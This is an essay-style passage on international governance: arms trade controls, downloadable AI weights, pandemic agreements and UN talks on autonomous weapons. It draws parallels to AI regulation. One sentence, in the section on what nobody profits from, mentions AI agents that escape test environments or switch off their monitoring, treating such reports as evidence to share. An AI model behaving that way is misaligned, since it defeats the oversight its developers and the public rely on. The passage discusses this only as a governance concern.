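The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty* examined whether the treaty's members had laws and procedures against diversion, the leakage of weapons from lawful to unlawful hands. The treaty generally had minimal impact in one group of countries, most of which already had well-established controls, although it exposed some gaps and prompted amendments. This would be expected if the states most ready to join are those with the least to change. The study is also better evidence about rules than about guns, since a corrupt storekeeper can divert weapons even in a country with an excellent law.

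An article in Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, says governments generally approve arms exports despite humanitarian concerns. A Stimson Center commentary on the treaty's first decade complains that participants at treaty meetings hardly discuss arms transfers.

Poor data explain part of the difficulty. Many states report their small arms trade to the UN's trade database only partly or not at all, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Data sources and caveats*, and smuggled weapons go unreported. When a government quietly discourages a sale, there may be no public record of that either, although it is the effect the treaty's supporters hope for.

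Deaths are easier to count but respond slowly to the treaty, because guns last for decades. Suppose a country has a million guns and imports 20,000 more each year. If the treaty halves its imports, after five years the country will have 1.05 million guns instead of 1.1 million, or 4.5 per cent fewer. Even if killings fell in proportion, the change would be smaller than the rise of about 6 per cent in the worldwide rate of gun killings between 2020 and 2021. Researchers could easily miss a real benefit, or supporters could credit the treaty with a fall that had other causes. The overall rate of violent deaths fell to 7.0 per 100,000 in 2020, six years after the treaty took effect, but the Small Arms Survey (2024) puts it at 7.3 a year later.

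I think the treaty has probably improved procedures in some countries that had few controls, but nobody has shown that it has saved lives on a large scale. The same is true of the Programme of Action, whose requests are even looser.

### Guns and downloadable AI models

Some AI developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download, alter and run them without the developer's help. Most people who do so have lawful purposes, as most gun owners do. Models and guns can also serve very different purposes. According to the United Nations' summary, *United States Briefing on Small Arms Conference* (2001), Bolton told reporters that many weapons had both a military and a civilian side, and gave the example of the army's automatic M-16 rifle and its civilian counterpart, the AR-15, which fires single shots. Delegates could not agree on a definition of small arms and left it out. An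 AI treaty would face a harder version of this problem, because a single model can have both useful and harmful abilities, whereas an inspector can take a rifle apart to see whether it fires automatically.

The politics of 2001 would probably recur too. A government with a strong domestic industry or lobby may refuse any limit on what private individuals can own, and others with the same interest can stay silent and let it object.

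The comparison is weakest on supply. Manufacturers produce 13 million new guns a year for the American market alone, according to Swissinfo's *Global firearm count surpasses one billion*, and each one has to travel from a factory to its owner. Customs officers can stop it on the way, and police can seize it later. Its owner also has to replace used ammunition, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires exporters to assess sales of ammunition as well as guns.

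A model can be copied without a factory. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Border officials enforcing a moratorium like West Africa's would therefore have little to stop. The sender also keeps the model after sending it, and seizing one copy does not remove the others.

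Anyone who downloads the model also needs specialised processors to run it. If each processor has 100 gigabytes of memory, it takes ten just to hold the model, and many more to run thousands of copies at once. These processors are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so governments can control their export as they control guns. Companies that rent out computing power can also check their customers.

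Controlling computing power is less effective than controlling ammunition, because firing a gun uses up the cartridge, while a processor can run models for years. Small models also need much less computing power, and a 10-gigabyte model fits on a good laptop. Controls on chips can therefore limit the large-scale use of large models, but they offer little protection against an individual with a small model that is dangerous enough.

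Guns are becoming slightly more like software, because people can make gun parts with 3D printers from shared design files. A group of technical experts met for the first time during the June 2026 conference and spent much of its discussion on these parts. Some states have made it a crime to distribute, download or possess the files. Other suggestions were to use software that stops printers from making gun parts and to ask online platforms to remove the files. Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026) notes that delegates often raised printed guns but said surprisingly little about AI.

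These measures are the closest precedent for controlling published weights, and they mostly target the services and materials people need to get and use a file. For AI, that would mean the websites that host models, the companies that rent out processors, and the suppliers of whatever an attacker needs next, such as made-to-order DNA. A ban on possession is more troubling because police would have to search people's computers for a file that most owners use harmlessly. The experts are also slow. They have until 2030 to agree on recommendations by consensus, and their chair concedes in a summary that new methods of making and trafficking guns are developing too fast for that timetable.

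The treaty's idea of assessing a transfer beforehand applies better to AI, but the assessment would have to change. An arms exporter can judge each buyer, while a company that publishes a model's weights makes a single, irreversible decision about everyone who will ever use it. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious harm, publication gives the model to all ten of those people, some of whom an official might have caught by screening applicants individually. A useful assessment would have to come before publication and assume that the most dangerous users will get the model, with any built-in safeguards removed.

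Supporters of human security still have good reasons to value downloadable models. A dissident can run one on her own computer without a company or government reading her questions. A hospital in Zambia can keep using one even if its maker stops offering it, as Anthropic did with its newest models in June 2026. Bolton's case for arming the oppressed is more convincing when applied to models, because most uses of a model threaten nobody. But it would not justify publishing a model that tests showed could help one person start an epidemic, since the dissident and the hospital's patients would be among those at risk.

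## Pandemics: cooperation against a threat that crosses borders

Infectious disease should be an easier subject for cooperation than mines or guns, because armies find those weapons useful but no government wants an epidemic. Since 2000, diplomats have argued for cooperating on disease both to keep states stable and to save lives, and the results give some indication of how well each argument works.

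### AIDS at the Security Council

On 17 July 2000 the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, adopted its first resolution on a health issue, AIDS. A UN (2000) press release records both framings in the debate. The British ambassador warned that AIDS could contribute to armed conflict by worsening political and ethnic tensions. Canada's representative argued that world peace also depended on "securing people against threats to their human security".

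In *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, the UN Security Council agreed that AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security", but it asked for very little. Nearly all its requests concerned peacekeepers, for whom it wanted training and voluntary, confidential tests. Peter Piot, head of the UN's AIDS programme, told the meeting that beating back the epidemic in Africa alone would cost $3 billion. Namibia's representative said that prevention was not enough for people already infected who could not get drugs. The Council expressed only "keen interest in additional discussion" on access to treatment.

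Many scholars treat the resolution as the moment when AIDS became a security issue. Rushton examined how UN bodies talked about the disease and doubts that the securitization succeeded, because they never dealt with it mainly as a security issue.

### What security language gained and risked

Political scientist Stefan Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006) weighed the benefits and dangers of calling AIDS a security threat. He thought the label could bring attention and money. In an article for the French institute IFRI, Elbe added that armed forces, whose members often caught and transmitted the virus, could do much to slow its spread.

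His first worry was that security language moves the response from civic groups to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the liberties of people with HIV. Security language also ties aid to the donor's national interest, and lets governments treat soldiers and officials first because the state depends on them. Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat also works against efforts to make it an ordinary part of life. A woman who expects officials to see her as a danger has good reason to avoid an HIV test, and she may then infect others without knowing it.

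Elbe did not think securitization theory could settle whether the gains were worth the dangers. In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark consider a stricter rule that would reserve security language for diseases that spread quickly, because such language may lead governments to suspend ordinary rights. HIV would not qualify, since it spreads slowly and people carry it for life, so a temporary quarantine would do no good.

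### PEPFAR and American interests

In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. KFF's *The U.S. President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) puts its funding to date at more than $130 billion, and PEPFAR itself estimates that it has saved 26 million lives, which works out to about $5,000 per life.

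Crown, Stenoien and colleagues (2026) arrive at a much higher figure in *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries*. They compared death rates in 30 countries where PEPFAR worked intensively with those in 67 that received little or nothing from it. They estimate that the programme averted about 84.6 million deaths from all causes between 2004 and 2022. Their estimate for 2021 alone is 7.9 million, nearly four times the number of people who died of AIDS worldwide in the epidemic's worst year.

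PEPFAR also trained health workers and strengthened clinics, so it probably prevented some deaths from other diseases, but an effect that large is hard to believe. The study measures deaths per 1,000 people, a rate that rises as a population ages even if nobody's health gets worse. *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* (Gaumer, Luan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the comparison countries already had fewer children and lived about ten years longer than people in the 90 countries PEPFAR funded. Ageing may therefore have raised the comparison countries' death rates and made PEPFAR look more effective.

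Gaumer and colleagues estimate that by 2018 PEPFAR had cut death rates in those 90 countries by 10 to 21 per cent. The lowest estimate comes from a model that accounts for what other donors and the countries themselves spent on health each year. They warn that this model may be biased too, because PEPFAR could have influenced that spending.

An early comparison, *Is there an association between PEPFAR funding and improvement*, found no significant difference in how adult mortality changed between PEPFAR's priority countries and others from 2000 to 2006, but the programme had only just begun. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* reports that the priority countries received about seven times as much HIV aid on average in 2006, but not significantly more for each adult with HIV. The early comparison may therefore also have been between countries with similar levels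 of funding relative to need. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that PEPFAR saved millions of people, though the exact number is uncertain.

PEPFAR is weaker evidence that security language saved lives. American officials had called AIDS a national security threat in 2000, but Bush presented PEPFAR to Congress as "a work of mercy", and religious groups were among its strongest supporters. Elbe feared that soldiers and elites would come first, but this did not happen on a large scale, since by 2024 PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people. American politics did shape what the program offered. For some years the law required PEPFAR to spend a third of its prevention money on promoting abstinence until marriage, regardless of what people in the recipient countries thought would work.

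A programme that depends on the donor's interest can also shrink when the donor sees that interest differently. In 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and limited PEPFAR to a short list of services. Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that the administration ended 80 per cent of American global health awards that year. Its "America First" health strategy replaces these awards with agreements under which each country gradually takes over the cost. *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) describes secret terms in these agreements and large sums that Congress approved but the administration has not spent.

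The Trump administration says it has made PEPFAR cheaper and more effective. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program* cites the administration's figure of 20.6 million people on treatment, the same as in 2024. KFF confirms that the number held steady in late 2025, but found that far fewer people were getting tested, starting treatment or receiving preventive drugs. People who haven't been tested don't appear in the treatment figures until they fall ill, so the harm would show up late. The Center for Global Development believes the cuts have already cost lives. Outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims because the United States had again failed to release its HIV data, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day* in December 2026.

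### Ebola and the soldiers

On 18 September 2014, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2177, which declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, in which the Council asked governments to lift general travel and trade restrictions on the affected countries. The UN set up its first emergency health mission, and the United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to Liberia.

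Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that usually keeps its distance from armies, had asked for military help two weeks earlier because its clinics were turning patients away. Outside governments had done little for months, so the security language probably sped up the response. But the help still came late. By the following spring, the eleven treatment centres that American troops built had treated only 28 Ebola patients, because the epidemic in Liberia had peaked before most of the centres opened. Changes in how families cared for the sick and buried the dead had caused much of the decline.

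Elbe's worry about armies had also proved justified that August, when Liberian soldiers sealed off West Point, a crowded district of the capital, and fired on residents who tried to leave. A teenage boy died. Governments abroad ignored the Council when they felt exposed. Within six weeks of the resolution, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. Ebola eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

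### Indonesia's influenza samples

Stopping an influenza pandemic depends on countries sharing samples of new viruses. For decades, national laboratories had sent theirs free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), whose scientists tracked mutations and supplied strains to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had by then killed more people there than in any other country. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Few Indonesians could have afforded the vaccine, and rich countries might have bought the whole supply.

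Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed national sovereignty over the viruses. Her critics replied that withholding them endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because nobody could tell whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people. Both sides had a point. Supari used a state's power to withhold samples as leverage to demand medicine for people, and it worked where appeals to fairness had not.

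After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A manufacturer that wants the samples must sign a binding contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving the same share for WHO at an affordable price. Manufacturers also pay an annual contribution, originally $28 million in total, towards preparedness.

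The phrase "as it comes off the production line" matters because a donation made after rich customers have finished ordering may come a year too late. The framework has two large gaps. It covers only influenza, and it was written around physical samples, while laboratories can now often work from a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can download. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let the promised doses leave their countries.

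### Who got the COVID-19 vaccines

Without such contracts, COVID-19 vaccines went mostly to richer countries. In April 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received more than 87 per cent of the 700 million doses given so far, and low-income countries 0.2 per cent. Nearly one in four people in high-income countries had received a vaccine, compared with one in more than 500 in low-income countries. At the end of January 2022, 61 per cent of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but only about 10 per cent of people in low-income countries had.

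WHO and two vaccine organisations had created COVAX in 2020 to prevent this. It would pool its participants' vaccine purchases and distribute the doses by population, starting with enough for the most at-risk fifth of each country's people. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. By the time it closed two years later, it had delivered nearly two billion, many of them after the worst waves had passed. Rich governments helped fund COVAX but had already made their own deals with manufacturers, some for several times the doses they needed.

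Export restrictions made the vaccine shortage worse. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India held back exports from March 2021 as its own infections soared. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. The United States used its purchasing contracts and emergency powers to keep nearly all its early production at home. The European Union required companies to get permission to export doses, and Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

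State-centred reasoning predicts that governments in an emergency supply their own citizens before they share, and the poorest countries' access to Covid-19 vaccines fitted that prediction. The EU and India were partial exceptions. Between December 2020 and late March 2021, EU factories exported 77 million doses, almost as many as the 88 million that EU countries received, while most Europeans were still waiting to be vaccinated. These exports mainly filled commercial orders from other well-off countries. India sent more than 60 million doses abroad, some as gifts, but stopped once its own epidemic became severe.

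Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population by the end of 2021.

In March 2021, according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026), many leaders called for a pandemic treaty on the ground that "no one is safe until everyone is safe". This appeal to self-interest is partly true, because new variants can arise anywhere, but a vaccinated pensioner in Paris was much safer than an unvaccinated nurse in Kampala, and European governments knew it. An appeal to shared danger works only to the extent that the danger is shared. Human security gives a reason to vaccinate the nurse even if her infection never reaches Paris, though that reason did not persuade enough governments either.

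### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia. Opponents had called the agreement an attack on sovereignty, so the drafters stated that it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

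The central bargain extends the influenza framework to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and medicines they make, as they make them. They would donate at least half of that. Members left the details to an annex on access to pathogens and sharing the benefits. According to PAHO, the WHO office for the Americas, no country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

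Countries have not yet adopted the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) sets out two competing models. Under the model African countries want, the country where a pathogen appears keeps control of the samples and raw data, and every user must accept binding terms before seeing them. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules, with more flexible access. More than 80 states have proposed standard contracts that would commit manufacturers to sharing benefits from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries reply that imposing the full terms on everyone would slow research, burden small companies and tempt scientists to bypass the system.

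Memories of COVID-19 explain much of the firmness on the African side. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* quotes Namibia's delegate, who recalled people burying their relatives "while vaccines sat unused in warehouses elsewhere". *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, November 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, told the talks that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic. The states that need vaccines have therefore kept the 2007 strategy of trading information for a legal claim.

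Controlling virus samples may be a weaker strategy now. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that it gives poor leverage because companies can often get the same virus from another country, and it is difficult to prove which sample they used. He would impose the benefit-sharing obligation when a company asks a government to approve or buy its product, since the company cannot avoid that step. Pakistan's delegate disputed part of this, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely and lawful access that everyone can trace.

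The talks remain slow. In September delegates were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The ninth round ended in November with considerable progress but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds are due in January, February and March, before a deadline of May 2027. The negotiators are seeking consensus, but Colombia has suggested voting on the disputed points.

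The International Health Regulations already require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency. Members amended the regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and the amendments took effect in September 2025. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits the changes with better detection and better access to money and medical supplies.

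The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations do not bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025 as an infringement of its sovereignty. President Trump had ordered withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. WHO lost its largest donor, and the Pandemic Agreement lost the government with the most influence over companies such as Pfizer and Moderna. Washington can still seek warnings and samples through agreements with individual countries. But a new virus may appear in a country with which it has no agreement, so leaving WHO is hard to defend even for an official who cares only about Americans.

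### What governments and AI companies could share

The pandemic system has counterparts for each of the things that people outside an AI laboratory would need in order to protect themselves.

| | Outbreaks | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Virus samples and sequences | Test results showing what a model can do |
| Early warning | Notice to WHO within 24 hours | Prompt reports of incidents |
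| Protection | Vaccines, tests, medicines | Repaired software, defensive models, computing power |
| Who usually has the evidence | The country where the outbreak starts | The company that built the model |
| Who usually has the protection | Manufacturers in a few countries | Often the same company |

If there had been a duty to report within 24 hours, the Australian government might not have waited about three months to hear of the Medicare breach. The Health Regulations set a sensible trigger for such a duty, because they require a country to report an event that *may* be an emergency, before anyone is sure. A UN body such as the new scientific panel on AI could receive the reports, though some would contain details too dangerous to circulate widely.

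Reporting a danger must not ruin the country or company that reports it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, which may make the next country hesitate to report. AI companies saw something similar when the American government took two of Anthropic's models off the market over a suspected danger. A company that expects to lose a product whenever it reports a flaw will be tempted to stop looking for flaws. A law on halting models, like the one for grounding aircraft, should therefore treat companies that report flaws promptly better than those that conceal them.

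The influenza contracts could be a model for sharing protection. AI companies could promise in advance to reserve, say, a tenth of their computing power during a major cyberattack for hospitals and grid operators in countries without leading laboratories. If a company's models could check 5,000 hospital networks a day, 500 of those checks would go to hospitals in these countries from the first day. Without such a promise, those hospitals could wait months while paying customers and the home government went first. In one respect this should be easier than sharing vaccines, because a software fix can be copied for everyone once it is written. When outsiders go without, it is usually because a company or government has restricted access, as the American authorities did in June.

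The table's last two rows show a serious problem, because a country without a leading AI laboratory has much less to offer in exchange than Indonesia, which had something manufacturers needed. Such a country can still offer evidence of the harm that models do on its territory, and an attacked hospital may notice things that the developer cannot. Love's argument suggests that control over market access would give states more leverage. A group of states that barred untested models from its markets could also demand safety reports and emergency access. A company could leave a small market, but it could hardly leave all of Europe, Africa and South-East Asia.

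### Nobody profits from an outbreak

The greatest difference between pandemics and advanced AI is that a country with an outbreak wants to get rid of it, while an AI laboratory has spent billions of dollars to build a system that may be dangerous. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country $4 billion in lost trade and travel, but brings help that cuts the damage from the disease from $10 billion to $5 billion. The country loses $9 billion if it reports and $10 billion if it doesn't, so it does slightly better by reporting, even if it cares nothing for its neighbours.

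Now suppose that a company discovers that its new model can help criminals break into hospitals. Reporting this would delay the release and cost $6 billion in sales. It would also reduce the company's own later losses, mainly from lawsuits, from $2 billion to $1 billion, while the hospitals bear most of the harm. The company loses $7 billion if it reports and $2 billion if it stays silent. To make reporting worthwhile, a regulator would have to make silence cost an extra $5 billion on average. If it discovers one concealment in four, the fine must exceed $20 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

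The contrast is weaker in practice. Governments have hidden outbreaks to protect trade or their own reputation, as China did with SARS in early 2003, and the Soviet Union cultivated diseases as weapons. Companies have also volunteered bad news, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they told the American government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography. But both companies rely on that cryptography and could hardly have sold an attack on it to ordinary customers, so the disclosure cost them less than a report that stopped a popular product would have.

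States may also keep evidence of a dangerous ability secret so that they can use it, as with the flaw in the electricity grids. That motive doesn't apply to evidence about loss of control, because no owner gains from a system that ignores its instructions. Reports of an agent that escaped its test environment or switched off its monitoring are therefore AI's closest equivalent to a virus sample, and rivals have the most reason to exchange them. Even these reports can reveal how a company trains its models, so the company would want to remove such details first.

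The slowness of pandemic negotiations is another reason not to copy the system unchanged for AI. Negotiators took four years after Indonesia's refusal to agree on the influenza framework, and the talks on the annex will have taken almost two if they finish on time. Pandemic influenza posed much the same kind of danger in 2011 as in 2007, but an AI agreement that listed specific models or abilities would be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it. It would therefore have to set a fixed duty to report and let technical experts update the list.

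## Autonomous weapons and AI talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. These talks are the most direct test of human security methods on AI, because veterans of the landmine campaign are using those methods again, under the same convention where governments failed to agree on a mine ban in 1996.

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol twenty kilometres of road and destroy military lorries. If the drone transmits a picture and a pilot decides whether to fire, a person has chosen the target. If the drone's software matches the picture against stored images of lorries and fires by itself, nobody has chosen that particular vehicle, and the officer may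 never learn that it was carrying refugees. A soldier who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it either, but the mine stays in one place while the drone patrols the whole road.

Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A ban would therefore come early in the weapon's history, unlike the mine treaty, which came after armies had laid mines for decades.

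### What the campaign took from landmines

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civic groups, began its public campaign in 2013. Its founders included Human Rights Watch, which had also helped found the campaign to ban landmines, and Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with that campaign. The first coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, Mary Wareham, had also worked on the mine ban.

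The coalition also uses methods from earlier weapons campaigns. Its name stigmatizes the weapon, and its lawyers start from the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, then ask how software could apply it. As before, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty, and a group of small and middle-sized states leads the diplomacy.

Most supporters of new rules want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban weapons that target people, and any system whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A drone that targets lorries might remain legal under his proposal, perhaps with limits on where and how long it may fly.

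Victims of autonomous weapons are harder to count than victims of mines were, because someone killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as someone killed by a piloted one. Only the drone's records would show whether a person or the software chose the target, and the army that launched the drone holds those records.

Even so, the campaign has won over most governments. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists 42 states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. By November 2026 some 100 states supported binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots counted 130. The three figures measure slightly different things, so they do not show how fast support grew. Finland was among the 42 while it was leaving the mine treaty. These positions are compatible because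 a treaty agreed by consensus would also bind Russia.

### What the experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons now has 128 parties, each with a veto. If each party independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections are less random, but with so many possible vetoes, delegates weaken a text even when nearly everyone likes it.

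A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, described the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, in an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the experts had agreed on what distinguishes a lethal autonomous weapon from other weapons, and on ways to reduce risks and keep someone responsible. They had also confirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people must exercise control and judgement over their use.

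Brazil's delegate regretted that the final agreed text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, which every earlier draft had included, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker. Austria's delegate blamed fundamental changes a few delegations had made at the last minute. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian representatives had removed the ethical safeguards.

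Traceability matters to the families of the refugees in the lorry because, without a record of what the drone detected and why it fired, they cannot prove that anyone was at fault.

### The Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. It was to decide whether to turn the experts' text into a treaty, but first had to settle who could speak. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day and to stop them if any state found them too political. Its main target was the European Union, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that because of this dispute, two smaller meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda. The United States also opposed the Russian conditions.

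Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates continued informally in closed meetings. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico, that observers had to stay outside. The landmine campaigners had built much of their influence by talking to delegates and correcting them immediately.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. The negotiations were to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal with a later deadline of 2028. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what happened to that proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty,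 but his account of the outcome agrees with the news agencies'.

By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the diplomats' sign for disputed words. Over the next day and a half the supporters gave up one point after another:

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
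| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Its head of delegation reportedly claimed that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. Under the final decision, a group of experts is to report in 2028, and the instrument's legal force remains open. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

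Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favorably. The positive view has some merit, because states must now work on an instrument, which the experts' previous mandate did not require. However, Russia and the United States can each still block any sentence in that instrument.

### Why the objectors objected

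At the September meeting, Russia's delegate argued that the laws of war already cover weapons that use AI, and said he saw no convincing case for further preventive restrictions. He said autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He accepted that people must control them, but wanted each state to decide how.

The first argument is incomplete, and it returns the burden of proof to the weapon's critics, who bore it until the landmine campaigners shifted it. The laws of war prohibited indiscriminate attacks long before 1997, but mines kept injuring farmers because a general rule leaves each commander to judge his own weapon. The claim about civilians deserves more attention from supporters of human security. A drone that recognises a tank in open country may well kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. The claim is much less convincing for weapons that target people, since software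 would have to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or notice that a soldier is trying to surrender.

The American delegate, unnamed in the transcript, sounded friendlier in September. The delegate praised the experts' text but asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These are real technical questions. If an army updates a drone's software every week, someone has to decide which updates require a new review. But none of these questions requires leaving out the aim of a binding treaty. In October, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. By November, the United States was proposing five more years of talks on optional guidelines, Stanciuc reports.

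Other governments had reservations too. India's delegate argued that states face different security realities and should not stigmatise a new technology. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, although both had been among the 42 states ready to negotiate a year earlier. China supported developing rules within the convention but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Campaigners blame Russia and the United States, with good reason, but a few other states may have been glad to avoid objecting themselves, as happened in the 2001 small arms talks.

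The result fits the state-centred prediction that powerful states stay out of bans on weapons useful to them. Autonomous weapons meet the earlier test of usefulness, since an armed force with its own command for autonomous warfare is plainly planning operations around them. Judging by the landmine record, stigma can outweigh a modest military advantage, but the advantage of autonomous weapons appears much larger. A drone that needs no radio link keeps flying when the enemy jams radio signals, and one operator can send out dozens.

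### Stay in the convention or leave it

States that want a treaty can keep working under the consensus rule until 2028, or negotiate among themselves as the supporters of a mine ban did in 1997.

The case for staying in the current forum depends on which states take part in it. Singapore's delegate said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out of it. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving them elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen the divisions. The experts' report partly supports this argument. Russia, the United States, China and India all accepted that people must exercise control and judgement over the weapons, and a treaty made without these states could not have obtained their agreement. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the conference that leaving with "empty hands"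 would be terrible, and fear of that outcome helps to explain why the seven proposers gave way.

The case for moving the talks outside the convention is that the objectors have no reason to change their minds by 2028. The convention has not banned a weapon since blinding lasers in 1995. In September, Panama's delegate doubted whether repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost, and suggested at most five days of meetings if the mandate stayed the same. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

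Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, are the closer precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* reproduces a request that six delegations made to this convention in October 2006. Four of the six (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) were also among the seven in 2026. When the request failed to win consensus, Norway invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. More than 100 states have joined. Russia and Ukraine have not, and both have used cluster munitions in their war. The United States has supplied them to Ukraine. A separate process can produce a strong treaty quickly, but it does little to restrain the armies most likely to fight a large war.

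Suppose, using invented figures, that a treaty agreed by consensus would cover every autonomous weapon, while a separate treaty would cover only the 20 per cent owned by its members. If the separate treaty had an 80 per cent chance of success, it would cover 16 per cent of the weapons on average (0.8 × 0.2), so waiting for consensus would be better only if its chance of success were above 16 per cent. This assumes that both treaties would be equally strict, but after what happened to the wording in November, a text that Russia accepted would probably be much weaker.

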